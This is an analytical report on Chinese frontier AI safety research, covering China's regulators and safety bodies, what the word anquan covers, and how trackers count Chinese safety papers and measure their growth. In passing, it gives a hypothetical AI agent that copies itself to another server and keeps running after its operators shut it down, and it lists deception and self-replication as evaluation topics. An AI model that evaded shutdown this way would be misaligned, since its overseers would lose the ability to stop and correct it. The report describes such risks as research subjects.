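# Frontier AI Safety Research in China and the Prospects for US–China Safety Agreements

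## The question, the institutions and the vocabulary

Frontier AI safety research is technical work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Chinese universities, state laboratories and companies publish a growing number of papers on it. Some people in both China and the United States think this growth should make it easier for the two governments to agree on limits, because if their scientists study the same dangers with similar methods, the governments have a common body of facts to work from.

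Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Alex Colville quotes and disputes this line in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), arguing that Western researchers are imagining much of the convergence. A Chinese research centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

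The argument from shared science to agreement is a chain of separate claims, and each of them could be false while the others hold:

1. Chinese output of frontier AI safety research is growing, by a definition that stays the same from year to year.
2. The papers concern the same risks that worry American researchers. A test for politically sensitive answers may have "safety" in its title and still give an American negotiator nothing to work with.
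3. The research reflects what Chinese developers and the Chinese state care about. Professors can publish on a danger that officials rank low. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, reported in *AI Safety in China #24* that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.
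4. Scientists in the two countries share the work, despite export controls and mutual suspicion.
5. Governments build on it. They could also sign an agreement for other reasons, such as a frightening incident or a summit that needed a result, and then the research would have made little difference.

The science could still have value if the last link failed. Singer, Elmgren and Guest argue in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that ideas about AI safety can spread into each country's own rules without a treaty, as long as they suit national interests. That would be a gain, but a different one from an agreement.

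### Risks, tests and models

Two kinds of severe risk come up throughout the debate. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause serious harm, for example when a criminal gets a model to write malware or a terrorist gets help with a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. An example would be an AI agent that copied itself to a second server and kept running there after its operators switched off the first.

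Researchers look for both with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes more than 200 questions on topics such as chemical harm and cyberattacks. A tester can put these questions to a model and record which ones it answers.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released one called GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST, the American standards agency, later published an assessment of it. Anyone can test the model without Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai cannot take back copies already downloaded.

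Frontier AI safety, as defined here, excludes work on bias, privacy and content moderation, though the boundary is not always clear. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI also counted narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering, as "frontier AI", but excluded autonomous weapons.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for harm that an AI system might do and "security" for protecting the system from attack or theft. In official Chinese usage, *anquan* can also cover the security of the political order, and so can include controlling what a chatbot tells its users about Taiwan.

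The breadth is deliberate, at least in some official documents. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the website of China's internet regulator that a single national framework on AI *anquan* protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American official would probably expect three departments to cover these in separate documents.

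A search for papers using the Chinese term therefore returns far too much. Concordia AI sorts the results by topic, dropping work on protecting model weights, data and buildings, and keeping work on misuse and on "robustness", a model's resistance to people who try to trick it. But robustness research can serve censorship as well as safety. A method that stops users from talking a model out of its refusals works as well for questions about Tiananmen as for questions about nerve gas, and researchers need not say which they have in mind. Test suites also mix the two. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) found that the "safety and values" part of one state-backed Chinese test platform checked for content "harmful to the national image" alongside content useful for cyberattacks.

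The problem is worse for negotiators, because two parties can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which is translated as "safety and security" in the English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. In response, China Media Project points to standards that the regulator issued a few months later with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. Those standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats academic research and public artwork as possible forms of terrorism and extremism.

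This is good evidence about the standards but weaker evidence about the commitments, since a company can help write a censorship test and also mean what it promises about weapons. Official concerns also extend beyond censorship. The second edition of the national framework, published in September 2025, lists nearly thirty risks, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and criminal use of open-weight models (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Sheehan and Singer also judged that control of political content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this was unlikely to change. A July 2026 study cited by HRIC (2026), a human rights group, supports that judgment, finding that political requirements were increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

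Severe risks appear mostly in guidance, while the rules that companies must obey mainly concern political content. A Chinese statement about *anquan* (safety or security) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which body made it and what that body can enforce.

### Who decides what in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most power. It regulates the internet, data and AI for the central government and is the country's main online censor. A company must pass its review before offering a generative AI product to the public. Elmgren and Guest expect that the CAC would make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. The CAC also writes binding rules, often with other agencies. In April 2026, it and four others issued a regulation on AI companions.

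The regulator's review has so far been mainly about social stability and data. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the process could cover more. Developers already submit a safety self-assessment when they register, and the regulator could simply add a question about biological weapons.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, formally belongs to China's standards body and works under the CAC. It wrote the framework that Sheehan and Singer examined, and Concordia AI covered a third edition in September 2026. These frameworks don't directly bind companies, but TC260's technical documents tend to become the checklists that companies follow. By Ng's account, developers' self-assessments largely follow one that TC260 issued in February 2024. In that document, TC260 told companies to watch for deception, self-replication and weapons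 misuse, but gave no concrete tests for any of them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs voluntary tests of AI models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the translation newsletter ChinAI, describes how CAICT runs the current round, with an open invitation to register followed by certificates and published results. Companies can launch products without a certificate, but having one helps to sell them. CAICT also manages the industry alliance that issued the December 2024 commitments. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, though Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China #26* that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

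The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute directed by Zhou Bowen, builds models and evaluations. It has no regulatory power, but it has influence through its people. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made Zhou the chair. One vice-chair comes from CAICT, and others come from the national cyber-emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The working group would be an obvious place to turn Chinese research on loss of control into standards, and its members come from institutions that together deal with every sense of *anquan*.

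Most of what Concordia AI calls "key research groups", teams that publish repeatedly on frontier AI safety, are at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. Professors there do not make decisions for the state, though several advise it. They are less independent than American professors, because the president of a Chinese university is generally a Communist Party official and research priorities follow national ones.

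Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise with no official authority, publishes the most cited count of Chinese safety papers. It has a stake in the field it measures, because it has also written a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and organises dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts. Its count therefore needs a close look, but it is still worth considering because Concordia AI publishes its database and method.

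### How China got a safety "network"

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Some prominent experts in China wanted a Chinese equivalent. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua who has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

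Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents to reconstruct what followed. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it meant. Rumours of a national institute spread, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up bodies and websites that looked like bids for the role. None won it outright, and in February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

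The coalition structure let the government avoid choosing between rivals, and it placed no new testing duties on developers that Beijing wanted to grow quickly. Canada, France and India had already taken a similar approach by building their institutes from existing organisations.

The association lacks capacity of its own. Eight months after its launch, it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year. Fu Ying has written that CnAISDA had government support, and an official of China's economic planning agency has confirmed it, but the association's exact tie to the state remains unclear. In July 2026 it still called itself a "collaborative network" and spoke of "representing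 China" in exchanges with foreign institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). It can speak for China in such exchanges, but nothing public suggests that it can make commitments on China's behalf.

The China AI Safety and Development Association uses different names for English-speaking and Chinese-speaking audiences. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a "network" rather than an "association".

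### The American counterpart and the three tracks

The closest American counterpart to CnAISDA is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its assessments of Chinese models from earlier that year carry the older name. Unlike CnAISDA, it is a government office that tests models itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

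The centre is an awkward partner in other ways. A NIST (2026) presentation lists tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China" among the centre's focus areas. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026), and that staff were reporting informally to the White House (PBS News, 2026). The centre also has no single Chinese counterpart. Americans would need to talk to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to compare test methods, and to the CAC to learn whether China would hold back a dangerous model.

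Diplomats classify meetings between the two sides by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the US–China AI Dialogue that the governments agreed to in 2026. Track 2 talks are among non-officials, who can propose ideas that no government has approved. In early 2026, for example, Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups held a workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. An evening event that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai in July 2026 roughly fit this description, with more than 70 people from universities, think tanks and companies, along with science officials from foreign embassies.

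The labels fit Chinese participants loosely. Fu Ying, a former vice minister, now heads a Tsinghua centre and counts as a non-official, but American participants still have to guess how much of what she says the ministry would also say.

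## How Chinese safety papers are counted

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety papers, in China or anywhere else, so anyone asking whether Chinese output is growing must first decide which papers are about safety and which of those are Chinese. Concordia AI and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, made these decisions very differently. ETO counts thousands of Chinese papers, while Concordia AI's 2024 dataset held roughly 130, based on the monthly averages it published.

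### Concordia AI's rules

Concordia AI described its method in the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. A paper had to pass four tests:

1. It came out between April 2023 and May 2024, either as a published paper or as a preprint, which is a paper that researchers post online before peer review. A preprint could therefore enter the dataset months before any conference accepted it.
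2. It studied frontier models, which mostly meant large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research.
3. It fitted one of a few research directions, adapted from the work of the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. These were alignment (controlling what AI systems tend to do), robustness, "systemic safety" (wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes) and monitoring (detecting dangerous abilities and explaining what happens inside a model).
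4. It had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".

Concordia AI did not name an archive or search terms on its methodology slides, or set a threshold for a "substantial" contribution. It also mentioned no outside reviewers, so its own staff appear to have judged relevance. The slides refer readers to a guide in its public database for further details.

The test about models removes the most papers. Concordia AI acknowledged that it excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but accepted this to keep the dataset clearly defined. The test disproportionately affects interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, which often uses small models because they are easier to analyze. Concordia AI found little Chinese interpretability research and partly attributed this to the test.

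The topic test is looser. Watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes both count as systemic safety, although deepfake detection has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

Concordia AI apparently counts a group as Chinese if either its employer or its location is Chinese. It kept ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of Chinese groups but left the team off its map of Chinese locations, because researchers in the United States did the relevant work. The list also includes a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing-based laboratory of an American company.

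### What makes a key research group

To find the teams that publish repeatedly, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, because the senior researchers who guided a machine learning project usually come at the end of the author list. Concordia AI calls these researchers "anchor" authors. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers in the dataset.

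A group can therefore qualify as a key research group through the work of one professor who has anchored enough papers. A laboratory where three professors had each anchored two separate papers would not qualify, despite having six papers in total.

Concordia AI has already changed this rule once. Its list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because it had introduced what it called a "much higher bar". It dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two Tsinghua centres whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four other groups. Meanwhile, the monthly number of papers more than doubled.

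Concordia AI released its 2026 edition in July 2026, with an interactive website. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports its main figures, including 28 key research groups, but not the rules for inclusion. The increase of 17 groups since 2024 may not reflect 17 new teams, because a threshold of three papers gets easier to meet as everyone publishes more. A professor who went from two papers to four would add a group to the count without hiring anyone. A longer counting period would also raise the count.

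The monthly paper counts are also hard to compare. In 2024 Concordia AI gave averages over six or seven months, whereas EconoTimes reports counts for individual months (around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026). Researchers tend to post preprints around conference deadlines, so a single month's count can be unusually high or low.

The definition of a frontier model is harder to keep constant. In 2024 Concordia AI counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not the older GPT-3. A university team in 2026 can run something much stronger than Llama 2 on its own machines. If Concordia AI has raised its threshold as models have improved, it now rejects papers that it would once have accepted. If it hasn't, nearly any paper on a language model qualifies. Treating the 2024 and 2026 counts as a single trend assumes that such choices made little difference, which needs checking against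 the rules of each edition.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's classifier

ETO uses software to sort its Merged Academic Corpus, a very large database of publication records from many sources. The relevant records here are AI articles with an English title or abstract.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with as few harmful side effects as possible. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labelled sample articles by this definition, revising the definition as they went. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, to predict the analysts' labels, and kept the rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to give rough labels to a much larger set of articles and trained a classifier on them. After testing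 the classifier on articles it had held back, ETO ran it over the whole collection.

The 74% figure applies to single rules, and a classifier trained on many of them together may do better. Still, no person reads most of the articles that ETO counts. Using the same software to classify papers from 2019 and 2024 keeps the method consistent, but any systematic error in the classifier is repeated across thousands of papers.

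According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts for China if at least one author lists an organisation in China. It counts only once, however many of its authors do so, and an article with authors in Beijing and Boston counts once for each country. An author's nationality or later move abroad doesn't affect the count.

Some records list no affiliation. ETO includes these in the world total but can't assign them to a country, which lowers every country's share. On its *AI safety* page, ETO attributes 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024 to China, or 12% of the world total. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though ETO counts many articles for more than one country. The rest must be articles from smaller producers and articles with no known country. China's share of the articles whose origin is known would be higher than 12%, but the table doesn't show by how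 much.

### Why the totals differ

ETO's figure averages about 94 Chinese articles a month over six years. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 a month in the six months before its 2024 report.

Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety. ETO includes bias, explainability, fairness and the robustness of any AI system. If a Chinese team studied why a car's camera misreads road signs in fog, ETO would probably count the paper and Concordia AI would not, because the model in the car isn't a frontier model. If the same team tested whether a large language model helps people make nerve gas, both would probably count it. ETO calls its definition "broad by design" and warns that people with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind.

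The authorship rules also widen the gap. ETO counts a paper if at least one author is at a Chinese organisation, while Concordia AI requires a substantial Chinese contribution. ETO mostly leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include policy papers, which narrows the gap, but only slightly because these categories are small.

Concordia AI's narrower count is more useful to a negotiator because its subject is closer to what the two governments might discuss. ETO's count is better for comparing countries because it applies the same rules to every country, while Concordia AI's dataset has no figures for the United States.

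ETO's own figures are not directly comparable between editions either. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, put the American share at 30% and the Chinese share at 12%. The edition for 2019 to 2024 puts the American share at 21%. The two periods overlap by five years, so replacing 2018 with 2024 could hardly cause such a fall unless American safety research had almost stopped in 2024. The fall is more likely due to changes in the data. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new edition uses more accurate affiliation records and an expanded classification of research fields.

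### Conference papers and citations

Counting papers from major conferences avoids some of these problems, because reviewers have selected the papers and the full list is public. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four categories: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general work on capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

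This definition is much closer to Concordia AI's than to ETO's, because it puts work on fairness and ordinary reliability in other categories. The study has no breakdown by country, but its data and code are public, so someone could add one. Conferences are also a poor place to look for research on some severe risks. Of the 2,328 papers, 55 fell under tests for dangerous capabilities and only three under biological risk, so a Chinese laboratory could do serious work on AI and pathogens and barely appear in the count.

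Citations give a rough idea of whether other researchers use the work. According to ETO, Chinese safety articles average 35.5 citations and American ones 48.1. The comparison is unfair to China because Chinese output grew faster over the period, so more of it is recent and has had less time to be cited.

ETO also counts the most-cited tenth of articles from each year, which largely removes the advantage older articles have from more time to collect citations. China has 916 of these articles and the United States has 1,643, or about 56 Chinese articles for every 100 American ones. The ratio is nearly the same across all safety articles, at 57 to 100. It may differ among the very most-cited articles. Tsinghua has more articles in the most-cited tenth than any other organisation, 145 against 126 for Carnegie Mellon University, but Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations on average.

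### The same 100 papers under three rules

The rule for assigning papers to countries matters more when researchers often work across borders, as they do in AI. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese news report on an index of AI research, puts collaboration between institutions at about 60% of AI papers and international collaboration at 29.9%.

In this invented example, a field produces 100 safety papers in a year, each with five authors, and every author works in either China or the United States.

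| Team | Papers | Authors in China | Lead author works in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in China | 20 | 5 of 5 | China |
| Mixed, led from China | 10 | 4 of 5 | China |
| Mixed, led from the US | 20 | 2 of 5 | US |
| All in the US | 50 | 0 of 5 | US |

ETO counts any paper with an author in China for China, which gives 20 + 10 + 20 = 50. Counting by lead author only gives China 20 + 10 = 30. Fractional counting divides one point per paper equally among the authors, so China gets 20 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 = 36.

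| Rule | China | US | Chinese papers per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 50 | 80 | 63 |
| Lead author | 30 | 70 | 43 |
| Fractional | 36 | 64 | 56 |

The any-affiliation columns add up to 130 because 30 papers count twice. Of all safety papers, half have a Chinese author and 70% are led by Americans. Both figures are accurate, but citing only the first makes Chinese output look large, and citing only the second makes it look small.

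Under Concordia AI's "substantial contribution" rule, China could have 50 papers if two authors out of five are enough, or 30 if the rule requires at least half.

The counting method also affects measured growth. Suppose the next year is identical except that ten of the all-American teams each replace one member with a colleague in China. China's any-affiliation total rises by 20%, from 50 to 60, while its fractional total rises from 36 to 38. Its lead-author total stays at 30 because none of the new co-authors leads a project.

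The choice of counting method can more than double an institution's total. In the LessWrong conference study, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. The lead-author or fractional count is better for judging how much safety expertise China could draw on if contact with the United States ended. The any-affiliation count also includes collaborations, which matter for the separate question of whether scientists in the two countries actually work together.

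### Where the counts go wrong

Some errors distort the total but leave the growth rate roughly right, because they are about the same size every year. Others change over time and can look like growth.

Relabelling is probably the worst problem of the second kind. A team that has spent years fooling image-recognition systems can apply the same methods to a language model, put "safety" in the paper's title and get it into Concordia AI's dataset. Some of these papers reflect a real change of subject, since language models do need protection from such attacks. But each one adds to the count, even if the researchers have changed only their keywords.

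Papers on content control are harder to filter out. The test about models doesn't exclude them, because censorship tests run on the same large models as tests for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI's 2024 report featured FLAMES, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers ordinary harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and the binding rules mainly concern political content. Some company papers on "safety" may therefore have begun as censorship compliance work. Such papers inflate the total, and also the growth rate if companies publish more of them each year.

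Missing Chinese-language research lowers the count. ETO says that Chinese policies have made publication data in Chinese difficult to obtain, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions about China's total output. The count probably misses only a modest amount of technical work on large models, because Chinese researchers who want to publish at international conferences write in English. It likely misses more of the work by state bodies. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, issued a Chinese-language research report on AI *anquan*, which ChinAI translated. Documents like this are closer to policy than most conference papers, and a count of English-language articles would normally miss them.

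Companies also do safety work that they never publish. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. Many of the 857 were presumably minor versions, since the average is about 95 per company, and the companies may have tested models privately. A paper count can't distinguish a company that tests in private from one that doesn't test. American companies also do private work, so it is unclear which country's work is undercounted more.

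ETO classifies researchers by the location of their institution, so it counts a Chinese citizen at Stanford as American and an American at Tsinghua as Chinese. Leaving out Chinese researchers abroad matters mainly to readers who take "Chinese" to mean nationality. ETO's method suits questions about agreements, because a government has more control over institutions on its territory than over emigrants. Concordia AI's treatment of ByteDance is less suitable, because it counts papers by the company's staff in California as Chinese, and these are weak evidence of what researchers in China are working on.

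Duplicates inflate totals. The same work may appear as a preprint, then as a conference paper and later as a longer journal article, often under different titles, which makes the versions hard to match. In the LessWrong study, 45 papers from a single conference had changed their titles so much between submission and final version that the researchers couldn't retrieve the full texts. ETO merges records from many sources and acknowledges that this can introduce errors. Even when versions are matched correctly, a paper posted in December and published the following July could be counted in either year.

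### The tracker's own interest

Concordia AI benefits if people abroad believe that Chinese safety research is serious and growing. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, handed out the first edition of the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and its staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI in October 2026 to discuss international cooperation. The message is reaching people abroad; for example, the host who introduces Tse in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes a growing community of Chinese researchers facing "the same safety concerns we are".

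Concordia AI has a fairly good record on the obvious concern about its count, that it gives borderline papers the benefit of the doubt. It raised the bar for key research groups even though this shortened its list, and it pointed out how little interpretability research it had found. In May 2026 it also reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, which an organisation that only wanted to promote Chinese safety research would not choose to publish. Its dataset is public, so a sceptic can check the papers and remove the weak ones. Two readers could also classify a random sample independently, and their rate of disagreement would show how much the count depends on Concordia AI's judgement.

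The other trackers have interests too. Georgetown's centre studies technology as a matter of national security, and the conference study had a grant from BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety.

### Quality and influence

In 2024, Concordia AI tried to assess quality by checking the honours of its anchor authors. In eight of the 11 key research groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field. Concordia AI called these measures "incomplete and lagging". They also don't measure the quality of the safety papers themselves, since a scientist can win a prize for computer vision and then write a poor paper on deception in language models. Concordia AI advised readers to judge the papers for themselves.

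The LessWrong study considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, but found that language models did this badly. Human readers sometimes disagreed with one another too.

Influence is even harder to measure with these datasets. A paper introducing a test that a developer runs before every release counts the same as one introducing a test that nobody has used since its authors graduated. Citations don't distinguish the two very well, because engineers and officials can use a paper without citing it anywhere that ETO would look. EconoTimes adds that Concordia AI's figures measure neither funding nor full-time jobs. Fifty-seven papers in a month could come from a stable profession or from doctoral students who will move on to another subject next year, and the difference would matter a great deal to a government that needed experts to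 check an agreement.

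## How output has grown and how it compares with the rest of the world

Concordia AI counted about six frontier AI safety papers a month from Chinese teams in mid-2023 and 57 in April 2026. The rise is large, but researchers everywhere published more over the same years, and the most recent figures come from single months.

Concordia Consulting, as it was then called, published the first edition of the report in October 2023. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reprints the executive summary, says the report is about 160 pages long and covers technical research as well as Chinese and international governance. The first edition listed 13 research groups. The next edition gives the monthly average for the period.

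| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| April to December 2023 | about 7 | Concordia AI |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 (one month) | around 36 | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 (one month) | 57 | EconoTimes |

The first four periods overlap, so they show roughly when the early growth happened. An average of six papers a month from April to October 2023 gives a total of 42. Seven a month from April to December gives 63, which leaves about 21 for November and December, or ten a month. Fifteen a month from November 2023 to April 2024 gives 90, which leaves about 69 for January to April, or 17 a month. The average for the whole of 2024 was 18. These figures are rough because Concordia AI rounded its averages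 and may have added older papers later, but they suggest that output nearly tripled within a few months around the end of 2023 and then changed little for a year.

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI also noted the plateau and suggested that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years following ChatGPT's release. It expected the pace to hold in 2025, and perhaps to increase if AI agents or AI for science attracted more researchers. By June 2025, monthly output was twice the 2024 average.

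### Who writes the papers

In May 2024 Concordia AI listed 11 key research groups, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. They included these ten:

| Location | Institution | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Tsinghua University | Foundation Model Research Center with the Conversational AI group (counted as one); Natural Language Processing Lab |
| Beijing | Peking University | CAISG/PAIR, an alignment team; Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab |
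| Beijing | Microsoft Research Asia | Societal AI team |
| Shanghai | Fudan University | Natural language processing group |
| Shanghai | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | GAIR, a generative AI lab; AI Security Lab |
| Shanghai | Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory as a whole |
| United States | ByteDance | Responsible AI team |

By December 2024 the list had doubled to 24 groups, including five company laboratories, up from two. Because monthly output had held steady, Concordia AI thought the growth in groups might mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject. But the database had also roughly doubled, from about 130 papers to about 270 by the averages above. If Concordia AI counted all of them, more groups would have reached the three-paper threshold even if no one had changed their research priorities.

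The July 2026 edition lists 28 groups, four more than at the end of 2024, although the April 2026 paper count was three times the 2024 average. Perhaps the established groups now write far more papers each, or much of the growth comes from teams that write one or two and move on. Concordia AI may also have raised its threshold for listing a group again, as it did in 2024. A few dozen productive teams would be more useful to a government seeking expert advice than many occasional authors, but the total number of papers doesn't show which of these China has.

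Universities host 20 of the 28 groups, according to EconoTimes, so companies and state laboratories have eight at most. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authors about one paper in ten, which would be five or six in a month like April 2026. Universities and public institutes also form the backbone of Chinese AI research generally, according to a Caixin report on an index of 118,000 AI papers from the start of 2025 to early 2026. The report says company researchers in the United States contribute to a wider range of work than those in China.

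### What they write about

Alignment was the largest topic in the spring 2024 report. Alignment and robustness together still accounted for most papers at the end of that year. Interpretability was a small part of the total at both points, though its share grew during 2024.

The subjects within these categories shifted more. The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* found that evaluations increasingly covered power-seeking and chemical and biological misuse, whereas earlier ones had mostly tested for toxicity and bias. Later in 2024, researchers published more work on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and on models that resist malicious retraining. Seventeen papers that year, about 8% of the total, had "agent" in the title. In 2026, the newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* highlighted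 new papers on agent security, interpretability and AI for science, though its selection reflects its editors' interests more than the number of papers on each topic.

The number of papers has risen ninefold, but work on each severe risk has not necessarily grown as much. A government could fund many robustness papers without learning much about loss of control, so the mix of topics matters to anyone who hopes to build an agreement on this research.

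### Allowing for the general rise in publishing

In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. AI writing tools probably explain part of the increase. Chinese safety researchers also have these tools, so some of the growth in their output would have happened even if interest in safety had not grown.

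Chinese safety papers went from 18 a month to 57 in the about 21.5 months between the middle of 2024 and April 2026, growing by a factor of 3.17. If arXiv submissions double every 24 months, arXiv as a whole would have grown by a factor of 2^(21.5/24) = 1.86 in that time. Relative to arXiv, Chinese safety papers therefore grew by a factor of 3.17 / 1.86, or about 1.7.

| Interval | Papers a month | Raw growth | arXiv growth | Relative growth |
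|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from April) to 2024 | 7 → 18 | 2.6× | 1.35× | 1.9× |
| 2024 to April 2026 | 18 → 57 | 3.2× | 1.86× | 1.7× |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | 36 → 57 | 1.6× | 1.33× | 1.2× |

From 2023 to April 2026, Chinese safety output grew about eightfold, or a little over threefold relative to arXiv. The 2023 row assumes that arXiv was already doubling every two years. If arXiv was growing more slowly then, the relative growth in that row should be higher.

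The last row is weak evidence because it compares two single months. If papers appear roughly at random, a monthly count typically differs from its underlying average by about the square root of the count. A month with 36 papers could easily have had 30 or 42, and one with 57 could have had 50 or 65. The 95% range for the raw growth factor is therefore roughly 1.04 to 2.4. arXiv's factor of 1.33 is well within that range, so these two months alone can't show that Chinese safety research outpaced publishing in general after mid-2025. The comparison with 2024 is stronger because its starting point is an average based on some 200 papers. By the same method, the range for relative growth since then is about 1.3 to 2.3. Chance is unlikely to explain that growth, but seasonal peaks or a change in Concordia AI's rules still could.

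Comparing safety papers with all arXiv papers can also overstate safety's growth within AI research, because the total includes physics and mathematics, and AI research has probably grown faster than either. If AI papers tripled in two years, the relative growth of safety papers between 2024 and April 2026 would fall from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2. AI papers would need to have grown by a factor of about 3.6 in two years to account for all of the relative growth. Safety has probably become a larger part of Chinese AI research since 2023, but most of the firm evidence comes from the jump around the end of that year, and the recent acceleration, which gets more attention, is less certain.

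The field also remains small. The index that Caixin describes includes an average of nearly 7,900 AI papers a month worldwide. Fifty-seven Chinese safety papers would be about 0.7% of that.

### China against the United States and the world

On ETO's broader count, China's share of the world's safety articles was 12% in both of the last two editions. Because ETO's data changed, the matching figures may be a coincidence, but they are not evidence that China was catching up. Neither edition covers most of the growth in 2025 and 2026.

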